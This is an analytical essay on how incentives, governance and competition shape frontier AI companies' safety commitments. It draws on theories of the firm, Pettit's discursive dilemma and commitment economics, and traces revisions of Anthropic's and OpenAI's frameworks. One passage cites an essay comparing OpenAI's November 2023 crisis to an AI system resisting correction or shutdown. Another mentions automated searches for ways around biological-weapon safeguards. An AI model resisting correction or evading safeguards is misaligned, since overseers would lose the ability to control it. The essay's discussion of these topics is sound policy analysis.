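# Companies as agents: how incentives, rules and competition shape AI firms' safety commitments

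## AI companies, their safety commitments and the argument about trust

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, most of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises to do or refrain from doing something for the sake of safety. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard it against theft, or to withhold it if the danger is too great. Several companies have since rewritten their commitments, so lawmakers who write rules for AI have to decide how much weight to give a company's promises and its reputation for keeping them.

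People in the field often call these firms "labs", a name from the years when they mostly did research. They now sell products to hundreds of millions of people, raise tens of billions of dollars and employ lobbyists, so "company" is more accurate.

### The main companies

Five firms matter most here. Their legal form and ownership as of December 2026:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It went public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that listing, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.
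- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and that of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, at 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board. OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing in June 2026, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.
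- Google DeepMind is a division of Google and so belongs to Alphabet, a listed company.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of share.
- SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It was called xAI until July 2026, five months after the two firms merged, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk has since announced another new name, SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to list its own shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

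Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France also train large general-purpose models.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a company says how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

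Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The dangers most frameworks cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

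OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR examined, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example, High and Critical. A model is at High if it gives a novice (someone with only a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. A model is at Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it could make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

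Suppose OpenAI is training a new model. Its staff first have to try hard to bring out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test would understate the danger. They then compare the results with the two thresholds, High and Critical. If the model has reached High, OpenAI needs security controls during development and may not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it has to pause further development if those safeguards fall short.

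Nearly every step involves judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and when a risk is small enough. At OpenAI an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the analysis of how a model could cause severe harm, but the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommended that OpenAI abolish this power. (The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.)

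Other frameworks use firmer or looser wording. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" its numerical benchmarks, although relying on them more than most companies did makes its framework sound stricter.

### Four kinds of commitment

A company can make a safety commitment in its own framework, in a pledge signed with a government, or in its corporate charter. A legislature can also impose one by law. For an outsider, the most important facts about a commitment are who can change it and who can act if the company breaks it.

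| Commitment | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own safety framework | The company | The company |
| A pledge signed with a government | The signatories jointly, though any one of them can stop complying | Nobody, in a legal sense |
| A clause in the corporate charter | Directors and shareholders, by vote | Shareholders, in court |
| A duty set by law | The legislature | A public authority |

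Companies expect to revise their own frameworks. All twelve that METR examined contain provisions for updating, which a company can use without anyone's permission. All twelve also contain provisions on accountability, but METR describes these as intentions to set up oversight. Outsiders who think a company has broken its framework can criticise it, and staff can resign.

The best-known pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more have joined since. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026. The company faced bad grades but no legal penalty.

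Charter clauses are harder to change. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this corporate form allows the board to pursue all three. The form does not fix how much each should count. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board and shareholders must normally both approve a charter amendment, so how easily the clause can be changed depends largely on who holds the votes.

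A charter can also protect some of its own provisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing, found that shareholders could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust itself and supermajorities of several share classes. The trust's protection after the listing is less clear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Delaware law lets only shareholders above a minimum holding sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so a member of the public whom the company has harmed cannot sue on that ground.

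Legal duties can overlap with voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue those that do not. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it, so the law makes a commitment enforceable only while it remains in the framework. In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is more specific about content, requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

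### Changed wording and changed conduct

Whether an AI company has changed the text of a promise is a separate question from whether it has changed its conduct. Critics often confuse the two by treating a rewritten promise as proof of worse behaviour, and defenders often do so by treating an intact promise as proof of good behaviour.

A company can change its safety commitments without changing its conduct, at least for a time. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. Such pledges govern a situation that may not have arisen yet, so a company's daily work can look the same after the change. Revisions can also widen a commitment, as when Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the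 company.

A company can also depart from its policy without changing the text. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. At xAI, they found written thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to any decision about release, a gap that comparing two versions of the company's framework would not reveal.

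The evidence for the two questions also differs in quality. Anyone can compare an old framework with a new one, but outsiders mostly can't observe companies' conduct, so the institute had to rely on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

### The argument and the rival view

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to let companies judge for themselves when a model is safe to release. Some members lean toward allowing it because the leading company seems careful. One argument against relying on that impression goes as follows.

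1. A company's people, procedures and incentives produce its conduct.
2. These change.
3. For AI companies, strong pressures act on them.
4. A policy outlasts the company as it is today.

Therefore lawmakers should judge a policy by how it works on a company under pressure, and not by the company's present reputation.

According to the first premise, a company has no character beyond its parts. Whether OpenAI holds back a model depends on who sits on the Safety Advisory Group, whether the leadership overrides them, and what the company would lose by delaying. If any of these changes, the decision may change too, even though the company's name stays the same.

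Several recent examples support the second premise. OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, leaving its nonprofit in control, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). xAI merged first with the social network X and then with SpaceX. Anthropic has formal rules for its founders' departure. Their controlling share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

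The third premise is about how strong the pressures on these firms are, such as investors' demands and the fear of falling behind. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and will slow down for safety only if the rest of the industry does too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI set a similar condition in their 2026 statements in favour of being able to pause. Each would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on verifiable terms.

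The fourth premise follows from how legislatures write statutes. Senate Bill 53 applies to any "large frontier developer", which includes companies under future management and companies that do not exist yet.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a company's present reputation is a poor guide to what it will do under pressure. Reputation could still be a good guide if people and procedures change slowly, or if pressure pushes every company in the same direction and the careful ones remain more careful than the others.

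The rival view starts from that gap and holds that companies differ in lasting ways, and that a policy which ignores these differences disregards evidence. Its supporters can accept the first premise, that people and procedures produce conduct, and draw the opposite conclusion from it. They can argue that a company with experienced safety staff, regular outside testing and a board that does not answer only to investors should behave better than a company with none of these, and that these features rarely disappear suddenly.

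Supporters can point to the Future of Life Institute's index, which the same three companies led in July 2026 as in winter 2025. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, against 0.65 for xAI and 0.33 for Mistral. Anyone who prefers the first argument can cite the same index, because Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh between those two editions.

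The rival view also has practical arguments in its favor. A regulator that ignores track records will spend as much effort inspecting a company that invites outside testers as one that refuses them. A company also has less reason to maintain a good record if it gains nothing from having one.

Reputation may even provide the information that the first argument requires, because some of it comes from how a company behaved when good behaviour was against its interests. The institute's account of Anthropic's military work gives an example. Anthropic was among the companies that had once banned military uses of their models and later sought defence partnerships. Yet it also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A supporter of the rival view would treat the refusal as evidence of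 how the company acts under pressure. A supporter of the first argument would point to the earlier retreat from the ban and ask whether the company would refuse again if it had different owners and a stronger competitor.

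## In what sense a company is an agent

How well a company's past conduct predicts its future conduct depends on what a company is. If Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand because of something lasting in the company, observers can expect it to refuse again in a similar case. If the refusal came from a balance among founders, staff, investors and customers that held for a few months, they have much less reason to expect that. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about what a company is, mostly without AI companies in mind. Some describe it as a set of contracts, some as a coalition, and some as an agent in its own right.

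The word "agent" has two meanings in this debate. Economists use it for someone who acts on another person's behalf, as a manager acts for shareholders. Philosophers use it for anything that forms judgements and goals and acts on them. The dispute is about whether a company is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

### A set of contracts

The best-known case against treating a company as a person is *Theory of the Firm*, in which the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) called the company a "legal fiction", an artificial construct that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual. In their view, it is only a set of contracts with employees, suppliers, lenders, shareholders and customers. These people want different things, and what outsiders call the company's behaviour results from their bargains, much as the price of wheat results from many trades. People rarely attribute motives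 to the wheat market, but they often make that mistake about organisations. Jensen and Meckling thought it "seriously misleading" even to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility.

Their theory still explains a good deal about how companies behave, because it looks at the individuals. A shareholder who hires a manager can't be sure that the manager will serve the shareholder's interests. The shareholder can pay for monitoring, such as audits and budget limits. The manager can pay for bonding, which means guaranteeing not to do certain harmful things, or promising compensation for them. Some gap between what the manager does and what the shareholder would want usually remains, and Jensen and Meckling call its cost the residual loss. They add the three together:

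agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Suppose a manager owns a tenth of a company and spends $1 million of its money on something she values but that earns nothing. Her shares lose about $100,000 in value, and the other shareholders bear the rest of the loss. A sole owner would bear the full $1 million, so the manager will spend more freely. She might spend the money on a private jet or, if she worries about the dangers of AI, on three more months of safety testing.

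On this account, a company can behave cautiously because a particular manager prefers caution and has some freedom to act on that preference. Its caution should shrink if shareholders monitor her more closely or if someone with different preferences replaces her.

### A coalition

Thirteen years earlier, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March had also denied that organisations have goals of their own: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes the passage as a founding statement of the political view of organisations. Cyert and March saw the firm as something like a coalition government, whereas Jensen and Meckling saw something like a market. The coalition's members never fully settle their differences, and its executives spend much of their time holding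 it together.

They hold it together with what Cyert and March called side payments. These include money, authority, personal treatment and, above all, commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. Such a promise changes what the school will do, as well as how a fixed sum is divided.

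An AI company's leaders could use a safety framework in the same way. Researchers who fear catastrophic risks may accept a job, or stay in one, partly because the company has promised to test its models and hold back dangerous ones. The promise is then part of what the company gives them in return for their work. If these researchers become fewer or easier to replace, the leaders have less reason to keep the promise, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind about the risks.

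Cyert and March also thought that companies manage contradictory goals by attending to them at different times. A company might deal with safety staff's objections while it drafts a policy, and with sales targets while it schedules a launch. The contradiction does no harm until someone has to weigh both goals in the same decision.

Departments also bargain with information. They slant their reports to influence the decision, and the people who receive the reports learn to correct for the slant. Directors judging whether a model is dangerous face this problem because they mostly rely on tests that other people ran.

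### An agent in its own right

Other writers accept that a company consists of people with conflicting aims and still hold that it can judge and act. The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. On French's account, if a vice-president has the authority to approve a model's release and follows company policy in doing so, the company has released the model for its own reasons, even if hers were different.

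Critics objected that a company's official structure often doesn't match how its people actually make decisions. This is a serious problem for French, because his account relies on the organization chart and the rules to identify what the company intended.

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) defend a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that corporate agents really exist over and above the individuals who compose them, and that this involves nothing mysterious. Their central argument starts from a voting problem that Pettit named the discursive dilemma and set out in an earlier essay, *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003).

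### The discursive dilemma and a release decision

Suppose a company's board has three directors and a rule that it may release a model only if the tests and the safeguards are both adequate. The directors think as follows.

| Director | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
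| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority thinks the tests are adequate, a majority thinks the safeguards are adequate, and a majority thinks the company should not release the model. This happens because the first two majorities are different pairs of directors, and only A belongs to both.

If the chair asks the board to vote on the two conditions and then applies the rule, the company releases the model. Pettit calls this the premise-centred procedure. If the chair asks only whether to release, which is the conclusion-centred procedure, the company holds the model back. So whether the company believes the model is ready depends on how the chair ran the meeting, although the three directors hold the same opinions either way.

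The board can also be consistent by letting the vote against release stand and recording that only one of the two conditions was met. It might then write in the minutes that the company considers its safeguards inadequate, even though two of the three directors think they are fine.

Under a rule of this kind, voting on each condition approves every release that a direct vote would approve, and some others as well, so it is never the more cautious procedure. Any director who votes for release has to accept every condition, so a majority for release is also a majority for each condition. If the directors answered each question by tossing a coin, the two procedures would disagree in 6 of the 64 combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. This would happen less often on a board whose members mostly agree.

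Adding conditions can widen the gap. Pettit describes a company whose three employee-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one even though all three oppose the sacrifice. In the same way, a board that voted separately on tests, safeguards and security against theft could release a model that no director wanted to release.

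The example undermines the common-sense view, which Pettit attributes to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, that saying a group believes something is just shorthand for saying that all or most of its members believe it. The example doesn't require a separate collective mind, since Pettit accepts that the directors' judgements, together with their readiness to follow a procedure, fully determine what the company judges. But outsiders who know only the directors' opinions of the model can't work out the company's judgement.

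One objection is that directors can vote strategically. B can see that voting on the conditions will lead to a release that B opposes, so B can vote that the tests are inadequate despite thinking they are adequate. That condition then fails by two votes to one, and the model is not released. The company's recorded view of its tests is now a result of B's tactics, and anyone who relied on it would misunderstand what had happened. This is a good reason to keep studying the individuals, but a weaker reason to deny that the company has a view, because B's tactics work only if the others will act on whatever the board records.

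Real companies also differ in how closely they fit the model. When a chief executive decides alone, the dilemma disappears and the company's view is hers. OpenAI falls somewhere in between, because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. One group can therefore find the safeguards inadequate while another approves the release.

### Being held to earlier decisions

Pettit thinks a group with a lasting purpose will face the dilemma sooner or later, even if it never votes on conditions, because its past decisions become premises for new ones. His example is a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September, those decisions restrict what it can consistently decide about other spending, whatever most of its members prefer.

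An AI company could get into the same position. Its board might decide in January not to release any model above a certain threshold without tested safeguards, and find in April that a new model is above it. If the safeguards fail their tests in June, the earlier decisions rule out release. The board could still vote to release the model, and the company would then contradict itself even though no individual director had.

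The board could revoke the January decision. Pettit accepts that a group may do this occasionally, but he argues that a group that always did so could not present itself as pursuing any purpose, and would lose its influence over its members and the respect of outsiders. By that standard, a company that rewrote its safety framework whenever the framework was about to constrain it would hardly count as an agent.

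Pettit also calls some groups "institutional persons" because they are answerable for what they have said before. A party that promises both lower taxes and higher spending is open to criticism, but if opinion polls show that the public wants both, nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word, because it never undertook to be consistent. Similarly, it makes sense to hold OpenAI or Meta to a published framework, but much less sense to hold "the AI industry" to a mood that prevailed in 2023. Pettit's claim is modest, since he describes such persons as being of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

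### The same company over time

A company can change completely and people will still treat it as the same company. xAI and OpenAI have already been through mergers and restructuring, and eventually every director and employee at both firms will be someone new.

In law, a corporation continues to exist until someone dissolves it or merges it into another, and its debts normally survive even a merger. That rule is enough to decide whom to sue, but it is little help in predicting what the company will do next, because the people and procedures behind a contract signed in 2024 may be gone by 2026.

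Pettit's account suggests a different test. Members of a group agent think of its past decisions as what "we" decided, and therefore as decisions they must either act on or openly revoke. By this test, a company remains the same agent as long as its current leaders treat its past decisions this way. If new managers dismiss an old commitment as their predecessors' work, the company is no longer the same agent, even if it keeps its name and logo. For Cyert and March, continuity is a matter of degree, because each departure or new investor changes the coalition a little.

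This affects praise, blame and promises differently. Blame as liability can pass to people who had no part in the wrong, because they also take over the company's assets. Blame meant to improve future conduct has to influence the people and procedures that now shape it, so denouncing a company for a past decision achieves little once the people who made it and the procedures behind it are gone.

Praise carries over less easily to a later version of the company. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand reflects well on the people who decided to refuse and on the arrangements that let them. A later Anthropic would deserve the same confidence only to the extent that it had kept those people and arrangements. A person who makes a promise usually expects to be the one who keeps it, but directors who adopt a safety commitment may be making it on behalf of successors they have never met.

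### Whose decision was it at OpenAI?

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a hard case for each of these accounts. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a largely new board.

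On French's account, both decisions were the company's. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, and the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion. The board also had the authority to take him back. So the company made a decision and then reversed it, as agents often do. But the official structure doesn't explain why the company reversed the decision.

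Cyert and March do better on that point. The directors held the formal power but had lost, or never had, the support of the rest of the coalition. Gibbons recalls the management writer Chester Barnard's maxim that good executives don't issue orders which people cannot or will not obey, and the board issued such an order. Gibbons also points to newer economic models in which power inside an organisation works more like a battle than a rule in a formal design, which describes those five days well.

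Jensen and Meckling would look at what each party could do and what each stood to lose. Employees could resign, and Microsoft could hire them. Many also owned shares that they hoped to sell soon at a high price. The directors had little beyond their votes. On this view, the outcome was an equilibrium among these people, and it is pointless to ask which decision was the company's, because a company, like the wheat market, has no wants of its own.

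Yet the employees acted as if the question mattered. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and appoint new directors, rather than simply declaring him chief executive and carrying on working for him. Bargaining explains who won, but the winners still needed the board to act, because only the official procedure could make his return OpenAI's decision and bind banks, customers and the employees themselves.

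The essay *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* treats the episode as a case of "institutional incorrigibility". An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The essay argues that OpenAI's chief executive was supposed to be under the board's control, and that the board's attempt to exercise that control failed, whoever was in the right. The analogy is useful but blurs who resisted whom. The board was the part of OpenAI with the authority to correct the rest, and most of the people in the company refused to go along with it, which is different from a company defying an outside supervisor.

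Pettit's explanation of how that can happen gives human beings priority over the groups they form, because each person decides whether to act in the group's name or their own. Most members of a large organisation endorse its decisions only passively, by not leaving or protesting when they could. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees stopped endorsing the company's decisions.

### The case for lasting character

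None of this theory rules out the rival view that companies differ in lasting ways, and there are good reasons to expect such differences.

A founder chooses the first employees, who help to choose the next ones. People who share the founder's outlook are more likely to apply, and those who dislike it are more likely to leave. Newcomers learn what earns promotion and which objections colleagues take seriously. Gibbons mentions economic models in which working relationships are hard to build and change, so an organisation's history continues to affect its performance. A new chief executive could not change the culture simply by ordering it.

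Founders also have unusual power at several of these companies. Investors often replace the founders of a growing firm, but the founders of Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic have kept voting control on most matters. The essay *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* argues that people should think of companies as optimisers rather than people, but it accepts that small companies mostly reflect their founders' vision and that some stay under the founders' control as they grow.

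The same essay argues that competition erodes this, because any company with "a shred of humanity" loses to companies without it. That is too strong as a general law, since it would apply fully only in a market so competitive that no firm could differ and survive. The essay concedes that the AI market is not like that. A handful of well-funded firms make the most capable models, so they have some room to follow their leaders' convictions. The essay concludes that the trustworthiness of chief executives matters, though less than incentives do.

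A better reply to the case for character is that founders' control protects their power, but their views may still change. If Zuckerberg became more or less cautious about AI, Meta could change quickly, because no other shareholder could outvote him. Hiring similarly reproduces whatever the company rewards at the time, so a firm that begins to reward fast launches will gradually fill up with people who like launching fast.

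A company's character can be real and last for years, but people and procedures have to sustain it. That makes claims about it easier to check. Somebody who says Anthropic is careful should be able to name the people and rules that make it careful, and say whose departure or which change in voting power would make them reconsider.

### How a company responds to incentives

Suppose a legislature introduces a large fine for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards. The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens next.

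Following Jensen and Meckling, one would ask who bears the fine. If it falls on shareholders while an executive's bonus still depends on the launch date, the executive may launch anyway. The fine will change conduct once shareholders change the bonus terms, or once the law makes the executive personally liable. Two companies could therefore respond differently to the same fine if they pay their managers differently.

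On Cyert and March's account, the fine strengthens some members of the coalition against others. Lawyers and safety staff can now say that a delay will save money. The company will probably adopt careful procedures for the releases that the fine clearly covers and keep its old habits elsewhere. Departments will also have a new reason to slant their reports about whether the safeguards are adequate.

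French, List and Pettit would also expect that a company that works as a group agent can adopt the new requirement as its own policy and apply it to cases the legislature never considered. It can also respond to things that cost it no money, such as a demonstration that its latest decision contradicts its published framework. How well it responds depends on its procedures. If the board votes condition by condition, director B might decide because of the fine that releasing the model is a mistake, and the board could still approve the release.

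These expectations are mostly compatible, and a lawmaker could use all of them. They conflict only if one accepts Jensen and Meckling's inference that a firm has no motivations or intentions because it is not an individual. That inference fails because a company, unlike a wheat market, holds meetings at which people adopt a judgement on its behalf, compare it with last month's and instruct others to act on it. A company can therefore have aims and act on reasons without having feelings, a conscience or a single will. For this reason, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, puts corporations and AI systems in the same broad class of goal-directed, non-human agents. Being an agent in this sense guarantees nothing about a company's aims, which its own procedures can revise.

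## What binds a company to a safety commitment, and how the commitments have been rewritten

A company that can revise its aims can also revise its promises, and it has most reason to do so when a promise starts to cost money. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best when someone announces it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it wants people to believe that it will never pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, though, the sensible thing is to protect them, even though nobody has lied and the government's goals haven't changed. People can see this in advance, so they build.

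### A promise to pause, in numbers

Suppose a company announces in January that it will pause development if a model turns out to be dangerous before the safeguards are ready. In this example, which uses invented figures, the announcement is worth $300 million to the company because it attracts safety-minded researchers and cautious customers. The company estimates a 20% chance of having to pause, and a pause would cost $1 billion.

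expected gain from the promise = 300 − (0.2 × 1,000) = $100 million

So the promise is worth making. In September the model does turn out to be dangerous. The company keeps the $300 million it has already gained, whatever happens next. Pausing would cost $1 billion, while breaking the promise would cost perhaps $400 million in resignations, lost customers and bad press, so breaking it is $600 million cheaper.

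A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes costly. The January promise fails that test. If researchers and customers had realized this, they would have ignored the promise and the company would have gained nothing. The company would therefore have been better off in January if breaking its word had carried a penalty of more than $1 billion. Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He observed that the legal "right" to be sued lets a corporation make promises that other people will rely on, even though it sounds like a burden.

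The company's third option is to rewrite the promise before September. Suppose the resulting criticism would cost it $100 million. While the chance of a dangerous model is 20%, leaving the promise unchanged and breaking it if necessary has an expected cost of 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million, which is less than the cost of rewriting. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost is $240 million and rewriting is cheaper. A company like this would rarely break a promise openly, because it would tend to amend the promise shortly before it applied.

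If the company's leaders sincerely want to avoid the harm the model might do, and would give up $700 million to do so, a pause costs them a net $300 million. That is less than the cost of breaking their word, so they pause. Such a company needs less outside pressure to keep its promises, at least until its leaders change or a pause becomes more expensive.

### What makes a promise bind

Four things help to make a safety commitment credible:

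- wording precise enough for people to agree on whether the company has kept it
- a judge outside the company
- a penalty for breaking it
- difficulty in amending it

A single serious weakness can keep a safety commitment from binding a company, even if the commitment is otherwise strong. For example, a precise promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it does not restrain a company that can withdraw the promise first.

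Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets one very precise threshold, for AI that automates research. The company treats it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress even more. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The policy is much less precise about what should follow, recommending that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic risks are contained.

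OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is clear about the required action but vague about what triggers it. OpenAI must "halt further development" only when a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" or meets a similarly broad description, and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an outsider the final decision on whether to go ahead. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The board and the trust that elects most of the directors must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' models creating much of the same risk anyway. Outside reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. They can publish their disagreement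 but can't block the decision. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

Neither document sets a penalty for a breach. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches and to commission, roughly once a year, a review of its compliance with the main procedures. These measures make a breach more likely to become known and so to damage the company's reputation. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

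Anthropic can easily amend its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If any weakening took effect only after a year, the company could not weaken a promise just before it applied, and the delay would do it little harm if it had good reasons for the change.

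### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" that became stricter as models became more capable. The company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this commitment. Its summary describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

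Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. The October 2024 version added a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

Anthropic also made many smaller changes before it changed the main promise. In October 2024 it moved from comprehensive tests every three months to every six, and dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. It said that frequent tests had crowded out better ones and that the science could not support a precise buffer. In the same revision it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025 it added another for AI that helps moderately resourced states develop weapons, and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety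 level by the time it had developed models at the level below.

The May 2025 revision is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it, since it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into force that same month.

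Version 3, of February 2026, removed the central promise. The new policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

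Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

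This leaves out the usual worry about an AI race, which is that several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Version 3 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must say so when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are no safer. It must also set and publish goals for improving its safeguards and report whether it meets them. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

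Later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic began to require public disclosure of any redaction, but it also reduced the group that must receive the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic still listed the July text as the current version on 2 December 2026.

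### OpenAI's framework and its mission

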